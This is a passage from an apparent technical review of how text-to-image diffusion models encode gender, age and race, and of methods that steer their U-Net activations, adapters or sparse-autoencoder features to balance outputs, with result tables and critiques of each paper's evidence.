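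The generator processes the prompt "A pilot sitting in the cockpit, preparing for takeoff" and versions of it with "a female pilot" and "a male pilot". All three runs start from the same noise, so differences in noise do not affect the comparison. Each run in Stable Diffusion 1.5 gives 81,920 numbers. If the male version were 0.030 from the neutral one and the female version 0.077, Δ would be 0.047, which is the actual average for pilots over ten scenes. When the model generated images from the neutral prompts, CLIP labelled 1.67% of the pilots as women.

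The results for all ten professions were as follows:

| Profession | Δ, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Women in images | Δ, SDXL | Women in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −0.0003 | 58.33% | 0.0107 | 60.00% |
| Scientist | 0.0088 | 41.67% | 0.0172 | 33.33% |
| Chef | 0.0138 | 11.67% | 0.0185 | 3.33% |
| Lawyer | 0.0145 | 25.00% | 0.0398 | 10.00% |
| Farmer | 0.0153 | 23.33% | 0.0472 | 10.00% |
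| Doctor | 0.0170 | 45.00% | 0.0371 | 23.33% |
| Police officer | 0.0295 | 10.00% | 0.0616 | 6.67% |
| Engineer | 0.0394 | 1.67% | 0.0428 | 6.67% |
| Construction worker | 0.0428 | 1.67% | 0.0736 | 0.00% |
| Pilot | 0.0470 | 1.67% | 0.0917 | 0.00% |

Professions with a larger Δ generally have fewer women in their images. The correlation between Δ and the share of women is about −0.86 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and −0.69 for SDXL. There are clear exceptions. In both models, chefs have a smaller Δ than doctors but far fewer women. A Δ of zero also does not mean that the images are gender-balanced. SDXL's teachers lean slightly male by Δ, but 60% of the teachers in its images are women.

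Zeng and colleagues conclude that SDXL is more biased than the older model. The images support this, since women make up on average 15% of the people in SDXL's images and 22% in the older model's. SDXL's larger values of Δ are weaker evidence, because the two models' bottlenecks differ in size, so cosine distances in them may not be comparable.

The samples appear to be small, with about 60 images per profession for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 30 for SDXL, since all the shares are multiples of one sixtieth and one thirtieth respectively. Four of the 100 supposedly neutral prompts contain "his" or "her", including one about a teacher and "her students", which could affect both Δ and the images. The figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are identical to those in *Decoding Diffusion*, so only the SDXL results are new evidence.

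Zeng and colleagues also tested whether Δ depends on how the prompt expresses gender. They correlated the results for "female" and "male" with those for five other phrasings:

| Phrasing | Correlation, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Correlation, SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| "Woman" and "man" | 0.92 | at least 0.96 |
| "A doctor who is a woman" | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| "She" and "he" | 0.84 | at least 0.96 |
| First names, such as Sarah and John | 0.85 | 0.62 |
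| "Ms." and "Mr." with a surname | 0.72 | 0.50 |

They say the values are lower for names because names also suggest age and cultural background, and lower for titles because titles are less strongly linked to gender in image captions. With only ten professions, a correlation of 0.50 could easily arise by chance.

### Descriptors and clusters

The same distances can show which physical traits the generator associates with a group. ChatGPT wrote descriptions of faces that do not mention gender, and SCALEX compared each with "a photo portrait of a man" and "a photo portrait of a woman". A description that leads to a black-and-white picture may be far from both, so the ranking uses the difference between the two distances. With more than two groups, it subtracts the average distance to all of them:

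d′ᵢⱼ = dᵢⱼ − (1/n) Σₖ dᵢₖ

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance from description i to group j, and n is the number of groups.

Among the hairstyles, a bald head with a well-groomed beard was closest to "man", with a difference of 0.201, and shoulder-length hair with soft curls was closest to "woman", at −0.208. Descriptions closer to "woman" also produced more images that CLIP labelled as women. In a comparison of racial groups, a curly afro was closest to "African", followed by a buzz cut with a clean-shaven face. Such rankings mix stereotypes with facts. Associating beards with men is hardly a bias, but the link between a buzz cut and "African" is more likely a stereotype.

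SCALEX can also search for associations that nobody specified in advance, by clustering the activations for large sets of captions. For captions of 24,700 food pictures, one cluster had only square plates in common and another had rectangular ones. Asian and Western soups tended to fall in different areas. Zeng and colleagues repeated the analysis with 500,000 captions from LAION, a web dataset of the kind used to train image generators. The clusters they name include weddings, basketball and phone cases, but none is defined by gender, age or race, so this search has not yet turned up an unexpected demographic bias.

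### Prediction without intervention

Across professions, distances inside the network predict the skew in its outputs. Because Zeng and colleagues only read the activations, the comparison does not show that the distances cause the skew. The prompt reaches the bottleneck through cross-attention, so a bias in the text encoder could produce both the larger Δ and the shortage of women.

They did make a few edits by adding the activations for "a portrait of a woman" and subtracting those for "a portrait of a man". The edits turned a king, a farmer and a scientist into women, but the paper doesn't report what share of the edited images showed each group. Li and colleagues, and separately Rishubh Parihar and colleagues, have steered the bottleneck and measured how balanced the groups were in the resulting images.

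## Steering the U-Net bottleneck towards balanced outputs

Two methods from 2023 and early 2024 balance a generator's outputs by steering its U-Net bottleneck. Li and colleagues assign each image a group in advance, using the random draw described earlier. *Balancing Act* (Parihar, Bhat and colleagues, 2024) instead adjusts a whole batch of images until its overall split between groups matches a target. Both teams tested their methods on early versions of Stable Diffusion. Most later methods kept the random draw but learned the vectors differently.

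### One vector for each group

Li and colleagues learned each vector with the denoising loss described earlier, using pairs of prompts such as "a female person" and "a person". For each group, they generated 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and updated the vector 10,000 times. Each update used a random image and a random denoising step, so the same vector had to work at every step. When generating new images, they added the vector at full strength.

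The team trained two gender vectors and three race vectors (Black, white and Asian) on "person" prompts alone. They then tested them on 36 occupations from WinoBias, a benchmark of gender stereotypes, and used CLIP to label the images. Their measure, the deviation ratio, is

Δ = max over groups of |share − 1/k| / (1 − 1/k)

For two groups, Δ equals 1 − F, so 0 means balance and 1 means only one gender appears. The average Δ for gender fell from 0.68 to 0.17, so the more common gender's average share fell from 84% to 58.5%. The table lists every occupation, with its ratio before steering in brackets.

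| Ratio after steering | Occupations |
|---|---|
| 0 | baker (0.82), cleaner (0.54), clerk (0.14), cook (0.72), doctor (0.92), lawyer (0.68), manager (0.46), physician (0.78), salesperson (0.68) |
| 0.02–0.08 | analyst (0.70), assistant (0.02), carpenter (0.92), CEO (0.92), counselor (0), driver (0.90), librarian (0.66), sheriff (1.00), supervisor (0.64), tailor (0.56), teacher (0.30), writer (0.04) |
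| 0.12–0.18 | attendant (0.16), cashier (0.74), designer (0.12), farmer (1.00), guard (0.78), janitor (0.96), laborer (1.00), mechanic (1.00) |
| 0.36–0.40 | developer (0.90), secretary (0.64) |
| 0.62–0.80 | construction worker (1.00), hairdresser (0.92), housekeeper (0.96), nurse (1.00), receptionist (0.84) |

Nine occupations had an exactly even gender split. Choosing between the two vectors at random would produce only two or three such ties, so the test probably used them equally often. If so, and if the vector that agrees with the stereotype always works, Δ is the opposite vector's failure rate. The "male" vector would then have failed for 62% of the nurses that received it, and the "female" vector for 80% of the construction workers that received it.

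The ratio before steering is a poor predictor of which occupations will stay imbalanced. Sheriffs, mechanics and nurses all started at 1.00 but ended at 0.08, 0.14 and 0.62. Once every image shows the same gender, the ratio no longer reflects how strongly the prompt favors that gender. In the toy generator of CEOs and nurses, means of 3 and 5 would both produce almost 100% men, but a push of −4 would turn most of the first group into women and few of the second.

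For race, the average ratio fell from 0.56 to 0.23.

### Adding vectors and reusing them

The vectors transfer well from "person" to most occupations. Li and colleagues also added the word "successful" to the prompts, because it tends to produce images of men. The vectors still reduced the average gender ratio from 0.70 to 0.23, although "successful carpenter" stayed at 0.66 while plain "carpenter" had dropped to 0.08. UCE, which edits how the cross-attention layers process listed words, scored 0.22 on the plain prompts but 0.52 with "successful", which was not on its list.

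Vectors for non-demographic attributes can also transfer. In example pictures, a vector for "running" learned from dogs made cats and people run. About 200 training images were enough for the gender vectors, and a generic prompt worked better than one naming a single occupation. The source of the images matters more. Vectors learned from CelebA photographs also moved faces towards the centre of the picture, because most CelebA portraits are framed that way.

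When the team added a gender vector and an age vector together, the average gender ratio was 0.12, compared with 0.17 for the gender vector alone. The test scored only gender, so it doesn't show whether the ages also came out as intended. When the team combined vectors against nudity, violence and other unwanted content, each added vector removed more of that content but made the pictures worse and less faithful to the prompt. The team attributes the decline to the size of the combined vector, and kept only two vectors.

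### Guiding a whole batch

Parihar and colleagues object to assigning each image a group in advance. By the time a classifier can reliably detect gender, some faces already have strongly feminine or masculine features, and forcing those faces to change spoils the images. To show this, they sorted generated images of women by distance from a gender classifier's boundary and pushed them all towards "man". The half nearest the boundary became realistic images of men, while the other half came out distorted.

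Their alternative processes N images together. At each step, a linear predictor reads every image's bottleneck activations hᵢ and estimates the probability pᵢ that the person is a man. The average of these probabilities is the predicted share of men:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ pᵢ, with pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

A loss L measures how far p̂ is from the target, such as 50%, and each image's activations move in the direction that reduces it:

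hᵢ′ = hᵢ − γ · ∂L/∂hᵢ = hᵢ − (γ/N) · L′(p̂) · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · w

The second form, which follows from the chain rule, shows that every image moves along the same probe direction, w, but by a different amount. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 for an ambiguous face and about 0.01 for a face that the predictor is 99% sure about, so ambiguous faces move about 25 times as far. Unlike a fixed vector, the push reverses when the batch has too many men instead of too few, and it stops when the predicted share reaches the target.

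The method needs a batch of images because a single picture cannot be half men and half women. With N = 1, the loss is lowest at p = 0.5, which corresponds to an androgynous face. Larger batches let some images be clearly male and others clearly female. For P2, the portrait model, the Fairness Discrepancy (FD) for gender was 0.108 with batches of 2, 0.062 with batches of 10 and 0.046 with batches of 100, the size used in the main tests. The method is therefore of little use to someone who wants only one picture. Each prompt also needs its own batch, since a mixture of CEOs and nurses may already look balanced and receive no correction.

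The method balances predicted labels, so the predictor's errors carry over into the outputs. If the predictor mistakes 10% of women for men and makes no other errors, guidance towards 50% men stops when only 44% of the people are men. The training labels for gender and race came from CLIP, but its labels for eyeglasses were too inaccurate, so the team used the dataset's own. The linear predictor averaged 92% accuracy across denoising steps on portraits from CelebA-HQ. However, guidance with a predictor trained on those portraits was ineffective in Stable Diffusion, so the team had to train a new one on 10,000 pictures generated from "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female".

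With suitable predictors, the method worked well in the paper's own tests:

| FD | Unedited | Each image assigned a group | Batch guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2, gender | 0.178 | 0.113 | 0.049 |
| P2, race (two groups) | 0.334 | 0.184 | 0.113 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, gender of doctors | 0.355 | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, gender of firefighters | 0.235 | 0.097 | 0.093 |

Balancing across the batch clearly helped in P2 but made little difference in Stable Diffusion, where assigning groups in advance gave nearly the same balance. Race and age were harder to balance in Stable Diffusion. For doctors, FD fell from 0.356 to 0.191 for race and from 0.488 to 0.194 for age.

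In P2, moving the bottleneck along a fixed direction, as Kwon and colleagues had done, is simpler than batch guidance and beat it on gender, with an FD of 0.001 and a better FID (37.4 against 50.3). Parihar and colleagues report visible artefacts in those images, which suggests that FID did not capture them. The fixed direction also did worse on race, with an FD of 0.214.

### Changing the starting noise instead

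López Olmos, Neophytou and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Directions*, leave the U-Net's activations alone and edit its first input. They generate 50 images from "a photo of a man" and 50 from "a photo of a black man", with some added style words, and save the noisy latents along the way. A linear support vector machine then separates the two sets of latents from one chosen step, such as the tenth of 50. The resulting direction d goes into the random noise before denoising begins:

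z′ = z + ωd

A bottleneck vector changes the image at every step, but this edit happens only once, and later steps can weaken its effect. The noisy latent is also more like a picture than the bottleneck is. Each position in its grid covers a small patch of the image, so d can contain something like a faint, dark face in the middle of the frame. This may explain why the method changed skin tone far more easily than gender.

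In SDXL, the share of people whom CLIP labelled as Black rose from 8% to 95% among men and from 1% to 79% among women. The gender direction raised the share of women among doctors from 0% to 52%, but shifted it by only 8 percentage points among firefighters and 3 among engineers. These figures come from applying the direction to every image. To balance a set of images, a user would apply it to only some of them.

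The evidence that d represents skin tone or gender comes from the generated images, not from the SVM's success at separating the latents. A flat boundary can almost always separate 100 points in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, even if their labels are random. The classifier also learns from partly denoised latents, but the system adds its direction to pure noise. Directions from later denoising steps needed smaller weights, and very large weights distorted the picture.

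The bottleneck edit can work together with an edit to the text. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the prompt calibration of Chuang and colleagues shifted the gender balance of generated doctors by 14 points, and adding the bottleneck edit raised the shift to 29. For firefighters, the combination shifted the balance by 4 points, slightly less than the 6 from calibration alone.

### FairGen and its adapters

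In December 2024, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FairGen*, moved the learned directions out of the bottleneck and into the cross-attention layers. For each group, they attach a small adapter to each of these layers. If the layer normally multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the output becomes

y = Wx + (q · x)p

The vector p is a direction, and the dot product q · x sets how far to move along it. The push therefore depends on the input, while Li and colleagues add the same vector to every image. Training adjusts p and q until the generator's noise estimate for a neutral prompt matches a target built from the frozen model's own estimates:

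ε_target = ε(neutral) + η · (ε(group) − ε(neutral))

This requires no labelled images or classifier. At generation, a random draw selects one adapter.

The team tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 100 occupations, with 100 images each. FD fell from 0.424 to 0.003 for gender and from 0.384 to 0.095 for four racial groups. Random draws within single occupations would give a higher gender figure. A fair coin tossed 100 times comes up about four heads away from 50 on average, which corresponds to an FD of 0.056. Unless the test used both adapters exactly equally often, the gender figure must have been calculated from all occupations pooled together, and pooling can hide opposite biases, as in the toy example.

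*FairGen* also added a penalty that keeps attributes separate by making the gender and race adapters perpendicular to each other, which lowered the joint FD from 0.143 to 0.047. Attaching adapters to every layer of the U-Net instead of only the cross-attention layers raised the joint FD to 0.165. Jiang and colleagues report that adapters trained on Stable Diffusion 2.1 worked almost as well on versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0. This is surprising for 1.4 and 1.5 because their text encoder produces shorter vectors than 2.1's, so an adapter that reads those vectors would not fit without changes.

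### RespoDiff and the prompt's meaning

*FairGen* compares two predictions instead of reconstructing finished images. *Concept Denoising Score Matching for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* applies a similar idea to the bottleneck, learning a representation that aligns the prediction for a neutral prompt with the prediction for a target prompt. The paper reports that its method produces nearly 50% less biased and harmful output than earlier methods, without being trained on particular occupations.

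Sreelatha, Nag and colleagues (2025), in *RespoDiff*, use an objective of this kind and add a second module to preserve the prompt's meaning. They first let the generator partly denoise an image, z, from the prompt "a person". The first module learns a vector r that makes the U-Net treat "a person" as "a woman":

L₁ = ‖ε(z, "a person", r) − ε(z, "a woman")‖²

The second module learns a vector s that pulls the result back towards the unedited model:

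L₂ = ‖ε(z, "a person", r + s) − ε(z, "a person")‖²

Training alternates between L₁, which updates only r, and L₂, which updates only s. A vector learned by reconstruction may have to account for other differences between two sets of images, but r does not, because both predictions in L₁ start from the same unfinished picture.

In the paper's main version, r and s are both constant vectors, so the U-Net simply receives their sum. L₂ would reach zero if s cancelled r exactly, which would undo the edit. How much of the edit survives therefore depends on the second module's weight, λ, and on how long training runs. The published results for gender in Stable Diffusion 1.4 fit this reading:

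| Setting | Deviation ratio | Match to occupation prompts (CLIP) | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.68 | 27.51 | 14.09 |
| First module only (λ = 0) | 0.12 | 26.12 | 15.63 |
| Both modules, λ = 0.5 | 0.14 | 27.30 | 14.91 |
| Both modules, λ = 4 | 0.29 | 27.53 | 14.17 |

At λ = 0.5, the second module restores most of the lost match to the prompt and reduces balance only slightly. The need for a separate vector for each loss is less clear. Sreelatha and colleagues also trained a single vector on both losses and report a ratio of 0.16, with worse image quality. But all three of its quality scores are identical to those for the first module alone, which suggests a copying error.

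Compared with the vectors of Li and colleagues on the same 36 occupations, *RespoDiff* lowered the average ratio from 0.17 to 0.14 for gender and from 0.23 to 0.16 for race. Image quality improved more, since the older gender vectors had raised FID on ordinary captions to 23.59. Some of the most resistant occupations also improved, with the ratio falling from 0.62 to 0.09 for nurses and from 0.66 to 0.15 for housekeepers. However, it stayed at about 0.8 for construction workers and rose from 0.12 to 0.39 for laborers.

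Combining attributes still causes some interference. Adding the gender and race vectors together raised the gender ratio from 0.14 to 0.20. Scaling the gender vector by 1.1 and the race vector by 0.9 brought the gender ratio back to 0.15 and left the race ratio at 0.16. The method also works on SDXL's larger U-Net, where the gender ratio fell from 0.72 to 0.26 and the race ratio from 0.57 to 0.23, with a small increase in FID.

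An alternative to all these methods is to insert "male" or "female" into the prompt at random. When Sreelatha and colleagues tried "a photo of a female engineer", they got more women, but often indoors with laptops, in less technical settings than in the original pictures. Their bottleneck vector changed the person's gender and kept the technical setting. They compared only example pictures for one occupation, so we don't know from this how often explicit prompts introduce such stereotypes. Rewriting the prompt has the advantage that it can name any group, while a bottleneck method can only use groups that already have a vector. *RespoDiff* has two gender vectors and three race vectors, and Sreelatha and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot steer towards non-binary or mixed-race people.

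## Sparse autoencoder features linked to gender, age and race

A steering vector for "woman" often carries other traits, such as youth or long hair. Researchers have tried to split such vectors into parts with sparse autoencoders, a tool that became popular in work on language models. They could then see what a vector contains and leave some of it out.

### Splitting an activation into features

A single neuron, meaning one entry of an activation vector, often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more properties than it has neurons. It can do this if each property has its own direction and the directions overlap. The overlap causes little confusion as long as only a few of the properties occur in any one image.

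A layer with two neurons can represent three properties as directions, such as (1, 0) for a beard, (−0.5, 0.87) for earrings and (−0.5, −0.87) for a side pose. The first neuron then responds to all three properties and the second responds to earrings and a side pose, so neither has a single meaning.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such directions from a large set of recorded activations. Shi and colleagues use a top-k SAE, which describes each activation h with at most k features:

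s = TopK(W_enc(h − b))

ĥ = W_dec s + b

L = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The encoder W_enc computes a value for every feature, and TopK sets all but the k largest to zero. Each column of the decoder W_dec is one feature's direction. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the directions of the remaining features. The vector b is a learned offset. Training minimises the reconstruction error L and needs no labels.

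In the example with two neurons, let h be (−1, 1.74), with b = 0 and k = 1. The encoder values are about −1 for the beard, 2 for the earrings and −1 for the side pose. TopK keeps only the 2, and the decoder multiplies it by the earrings direction, (−0.5, 0.87), which recovers the original activation. The autoencoder has represented two numbers without a clear meaning as one feature, earrings, with a strength of 2.

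### DiffLens

Shi and colleagues built a debiasing method, DiffLens, on this idea. They trained one SAE on the bottleneck activations of the portrait model P2, using 35,000 generated images, and they use it at every denoising step. The SAE has 4,096 features, of which 32 can be active at once.

The next step is to find the features that matter for an attribute such as gender. A linear classifier reads the bottleneck and gives the probability F(s) that the person is, say, a man. Each feature then receives a score by a method called integrated gradients:

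Sᵢ = (sᵢ − sᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(s′ + a(s − s′))/∂sᵢ da

For P2, the baseline s′ is all zeros. The formula raises every feature gradually from zero to its actual value and adds up how much each one contributes to the change in probability. A gradient taken only at the end would miss most of this change, because once the probability is already 99%, raising the features further barely alters it. Suppose that short hair adds 4 to the input of the classifier's σ function and a side pose adds 1, so that the probability of "man" rises from 50% to 99.3%. Integrated gradients attributes 39.5 percentage points of that rise to short hair and 9.9 to the side pose.

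DiffLens sums these scores over 1,000 generated images per attribute and over all denoising steps, and keeps the 30 features with the highest totals. It then multiplies each of them by a factor β, or adds β to it, and changes the activation accordingly:

h′ = h + Σ (new sᵢ − old sᵢ) · fᵢ

where fᵢ is the feature's direction. This is steering along up to 30 directions at once. Because DiffLens adds only the difference, anything that the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in h. Scaling has a built-in limit, however, since β times zero is still zero. If none of the "male" features is active in a face, multiplying them leaves it unchanged.

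The table compares DiffLens with two earlier bottleneck methods on Fairness Discrepancy (FD), measured over 10,000 images per attribute. Shi and colleagues ran all the tests themselves.

| Edit to P2's bottleneck | Gender FD | Age FD | Race FD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.226 | 0.592 | 0.718 |
| Fixed vector for each group | 0.003 | 0.606 | 0.317 |
| Batch guidance | 0.048 | 0.511 | 0.494 |
| DiffLens | 0.002 | 0.401 | 0.447 |

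DiffLens changed the gender split from about 66:34 to almost exactly even. A plain vector did equally well, given that even a perfectly balanced generator would average a fairness discrepancy (FD) of about 0.006 over 10,000 images by chance. The plain vector was clearly better on race, and DiffLens on age. On Stable Diffusion, too, DiffLens balanced race least well.

The settings help to explain the remaining imbalance. For age, the method picks "young", "adult" or "old" at random for each edit, but only the "old" features have a scaling factor β other than 1. Two-thirds of the edits therefore leave the generator's original mix of ages unchanged. For race, β is 5 for Black, 1.5 for Asian and Indian, and 1 for white. The factor for Black may need to be so large because scaling can only amplify features that are already active, and many of P2's faces may have no active feature for that group.

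An ablation on gender separates the contribution of the SAE from that of the scoring:

| What the method edits | How it chooses | FD | FID | CLIP-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Highest activation | 0.190 | 34.27 | 0.806 |
| Neurons | Attribution score | 0.072 | 41.68 | 0.860 |
| SAE features | Highest activation | 0.303 | 32.70 | 0.939 |
| SAE features | Attribution score | 0.002 | 31.93 | 0.948 |

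Amplifying the most active SAE features unsurprisingly made the imbalance worse than in the unedited model, because those features can represent anything common in portraits. Selecting features by attribution improved the balance with or without the SAE, while the SAE mainly preserved image quality. However, the ablation compares SAE features only with single neurons. The fixed vector in the previous table also edits the raw bottleneck, and it reached an FD of 0.003 with a better FID than DiffLens (29.85). For gender, the SAE is therefore justified more by what researchers can learn from its features than by its effect on balance.

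### What a gender feature contains

Shi and colleagues named the features by editing them one at a time and looking at the resulting images. The features linked to gender included short hair, a moustache and a side pose. The side pose was also linked to age, because it often appeared in images of older men. Amplifying the features for "Black" often gave people short hair.

They describe gender as a compound concept that people have defined, and their features as parts of it. This is partly unavoidable, since viewers and classifiers can infer gender only from visible cues. But a moustache is closely tied to being male, whereas short hair is largely a convention and a side pose probably reflects how photographers portray men. Amplifying all of these cues could produce equal numbers of men and women while making the men more alike, and the edit would still count as a success under FD. Comparing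 hair length and pose among the men before and after the edit would help test for this.

The problem is harder to detect in P2 because FairFace labelled both the training data for the linear classifier that picks the features and the final images. If FairFace tends to label people with short hair as men, the short-hair feature gets a high score, and FairFace may then label a woman as a man once the edit shortens her hair. This risk is real, since the FairFace-trained classifier in the transect study made many of its errors on women with short hair.

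Shi and colleagues report that the features' directions are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04 and a maximum of 0.17, as evidence that the features are separate. But in StyleGAN's W space, making a face look older still added glasses even though the age and glasses directions were perpendicular.

Similar overlaps appear outside image generators. In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on CLIP's encoders and switched off the features most specific to each group. They then measured how unevenly the groups were represented in the images CLIP retrieved for neutral prompts. Of 25 age features in the image encoder, ten leaned towards one gender. Switching off age features lowered the gender skew to 9.2, while switching off gender features left it at 10.5, close to the 10.6 for random features.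 For age and race skew, switching off the matching features had the largest effect.

In that test, the SAE's reconstruction completely replaced CLIP's image vector. This alone lost so much information that accuracy on an easy test with ten kinds of object fell from 99.5% to 59.1%. Mixing in 40% of the original vector brought accuracy back to 97.5% but increased skew. DiffLens avoids most of the information loss by adding only the difference.

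### SAE Debias

The same tool can edit the prompt instead of the image. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained a top-k SAE on the text encoder's vectors for 257,478 short biographies. These come from the Bias in Bios dataset, which labels each one with one of 28 professions and a gender inferred from the pronouns. For each profession P, their method, SAE Debias, subtracts the average sparse code of the women's biographies from that of the men's, and then edits the vector z of the job's token in the prompt:

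Δs(P) = μ_male(P) − μ_female(P)

z′ = z + γ · W_dec Δs(P)

The strength γ is a small negative number. For a profession outside the list, the method mixes the stored directions, giving more weight to those most similar to the new profession.

The test used the same skew score as Zhao and colleagues' test of SPD, again with 83 professions and ten images each. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the score fell from 85.2% to 83.5%, where perfect balance would score about 62%. The drop amounts to 14 images out of 830, which could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues report a larger drop for SDXL, of over 6%, but its Inception Score, a measure of image quality and variety, also fell, from 13.79 to 10.25. On prompts that name a gender, errors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell from 0.84% to 0.06%, while SDXL went from no errors to a few.

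The formula may explain why the effect on neutral prompts is small. Δs(P) always points from women to men and γ is always negative, so the edit pushes every profession towards "woman". In the toy example, this kind of shift reduces the gender imbalance among CEOs but worsens it among nurses. The SAE may also contribute little. Its decoder is linear, so W_dec Δs(P) equals the average reconstruction of the men's biographies minus that of the women's. If the reconstructions are accurate, this is the ordinary difference of means, which can be computed without an autoencoder.

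One of the paper's ablations suggests that some of the reduction in skew may come from blurring the profession rather than removing gender. Wu and colleagues replaced the difference between the two averages with a single average over men and women, which should mostly represent the profession. The skew was slightly lower than with the original difference in Stable Diffusion 1.5 (81.5% against 81.9%), slightly higher in 2.1 (82.8% against 82.5%) and higher in 1.4 (84.9% against 83.5%).

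### RAIGen and rare attributes

DiffLens and SAE Debias both start from a list of attributes. *RAIGen* (Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for attributes that a generator can depict but rarely does, without naming them in advance. It generates 5,000 images for one prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", and trains a Matryoshka SAE on the bottleneck activations. This type of SAE learns to reconstruct its input at several levels of detail at once, so a small first group of features has to capture the broad properties of the image. RAIGen uses only that group, 2,048 of the 20,480 features.

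Each feature i then gets a minority score,

score = dᵢ · (1 − νᵢ)

where νᵢ is the share of images in which the feature is active. To compute dᵢ, the method averages the CLIP vectors of the images, weighted by how active the feature is in each, and measures how far this average lies from the average of all the images. Both quantities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature for female doctors with d = 0.8 and ν = 0.05 would score 0.76, while one for white coats with d = 0.3 and ν = 0.9 would score 0.03. Rarity alone is not enough, since 62.5% of the features chosen by rarity had no recognisable meaning, compared with 20% for the full score. GPT-5.2 names the selected features from the images that activate them most.

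The search found women, people with afro-textured hair and framed portraits for doctors, and cats and dogs for "a photo of an assistant". Two vision-language models then measured how often each attribute appeared in ordinary outputs. Across ten professions, an attribute appeared in an average of 20.5% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 19.4% from SDXL. When 25 people counted the attributes in grids of ten pictures, the counts ranged from 0.7 per grid for CEOs to 2.6 for sheriffs.

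Dominant attributes were harder to identify in the features. The lowest-scoring features were diffuse or covered small patches of the image, and Sreelatha and colleagues suggest that common attributes spread over many correlated features while rare ones fit into a single feature. If so, amplifying "female doctor" should be easier than suppressing "male doctor". Suppression can also benefit the remaining groups unevenly. Sreelatha and colleagues tested a negative prompt against white people in SDXL, where white people had made up 95.6% of doctors and 87.0% of managers. Their share fell substantially, but most of the increase went to Black people and little to East Asian people.

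Naming the rare attributes in the prompt is a simple way to make them appear in images. When a language model added descriptions of these attributes to half of the prompts, the deviation from an even distribution fell from 0.50 to 0.22 in Stable Diffusion 1.4. This step needs no access to the generator's activations once the search is done. The search can only find what the generator already represents, so it will miss any group that the generator never learned to depict.

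### Whether another autoencoder would find the same features

A feature labeled "short hair" may not correspond to a fixed part of the generator, because retraining an SAE can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the language model Llama 3 8B and changed only the random seed. In an SAE with about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared across seeds. Top-k SAEs, the type used in DiffLens and SAE Debias, depended on the seed more than an older type did.

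SAEs trained on image models have the same problem. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) matched the features of two SAEs as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. An average of 1 would mean the two sets were identical. For top-k SAEs on DINOv2, a network that turns images into vectors, the average was about 0.5. They read this as roughly half of the features recurring, but it could also mean that every feature recurred with a somewhat different direction. They made the features much more stable by requiring each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations.

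DINOv2 recognises images rather than generating them, so this is indirect evidence about DiffLens. Shi and colleagues tested other values of k and other numbers of edited features. Gender stayed balanced each time, but they did not report results for other seeds.

An edit may still work when the autoencoder is retrained with a new seed, even if the individual features change. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that unstable features reflect low-dimensional subspaces that recur across training runs, but that each run divides these subspaces differently. Two seeds could then each produce thirty gender features that span much the same space and balance the outputs equally well, while individual features such as "short hair" and "side pose" would differ. They also found that unstable features tend to be rarely active, which matters for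 RAIGen because it looks for rarely active features.

The settings and training data also affect the features. When Sreelatha and colleagues cut RAIGen's first group from 2,048 features to 1,280, RAIGen no longer found dark-skinned doctors. With an ordinary SAE, it reported separate rare features for the right and left eyes. Replacing CLIP with another image encoder had much less effect, leaving nine of the top ten features unchanged. An and colleagues found that a "female" feature from an SAE trained on CelebA also encoded a hairstyle, while training on the more varied FairFace portraits produced features that matched the attributes more closely.

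*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 SAEs trained on two image generators and found that some reconstructed activations accurately but left much of their feature set unused, so low reconstruction error alone is not enough to choose an SAE. The paper also tested whether features that match a description can produce what it describes, using edits such as turning a dress red. The best single features achieved up to 86% of the effect of an ordinary steering vector computed from paired images. Doubling one feature's strength brought the image no closer to the target and nearly doubled the changes elsewhere in the picture.

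## Attention layers and attributes the prompt leaves open

Most edits to the U-Net so far act on its bottleneck, largely because early work found usable directions there. Zaleska and colleagues instead searched the network for the layers that determine a person's gender when the prompt doesn't state it, and concluded that self-attention is mainly responsible. Three months later, Gaintseva and colleagues balanced gender by steering cross-attention.

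### When gender takes shape

Papers differ on when demographic attributes emerge during denoising. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) starts from the observation that the early steps largely determine them, because those steps form the overall structure of the image. *LightFair* places gender later, with an example of a doctor whose gender is almost impossible to make out 30% of the way through denoising. Cues such as hair and facial features appear only afterwards.

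Part of the disagreement is about what counts as settled. If the generator adds no fresh noise along the way, the starting noise and the prompt determine the final gender before the first step. It isn't visible at that point, and simple probes can't predict it well. In tests by Zaleska and colleagues, probes did clearly better than guessing only from about step 15. Steering that begins at step 15 can still change the person in the image from a man to a woman.

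### Chance cues in the noise

Both kinds of attention use the same formula:

output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each image position has a query, a row of Q with length d. Each prompt token in cross-attention, or image position in self-attention, has a key in K and a value in V. The softmax turns the similarity between queries and keys into weights that sum to 1, so every image position receives a weighted average of the values. Earlier work usually linked cross-attention to the content of the prompt and self-attention to layout. *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing* (2024), for example, uses self-attention maps to preserve an image's spatial structure during editing.

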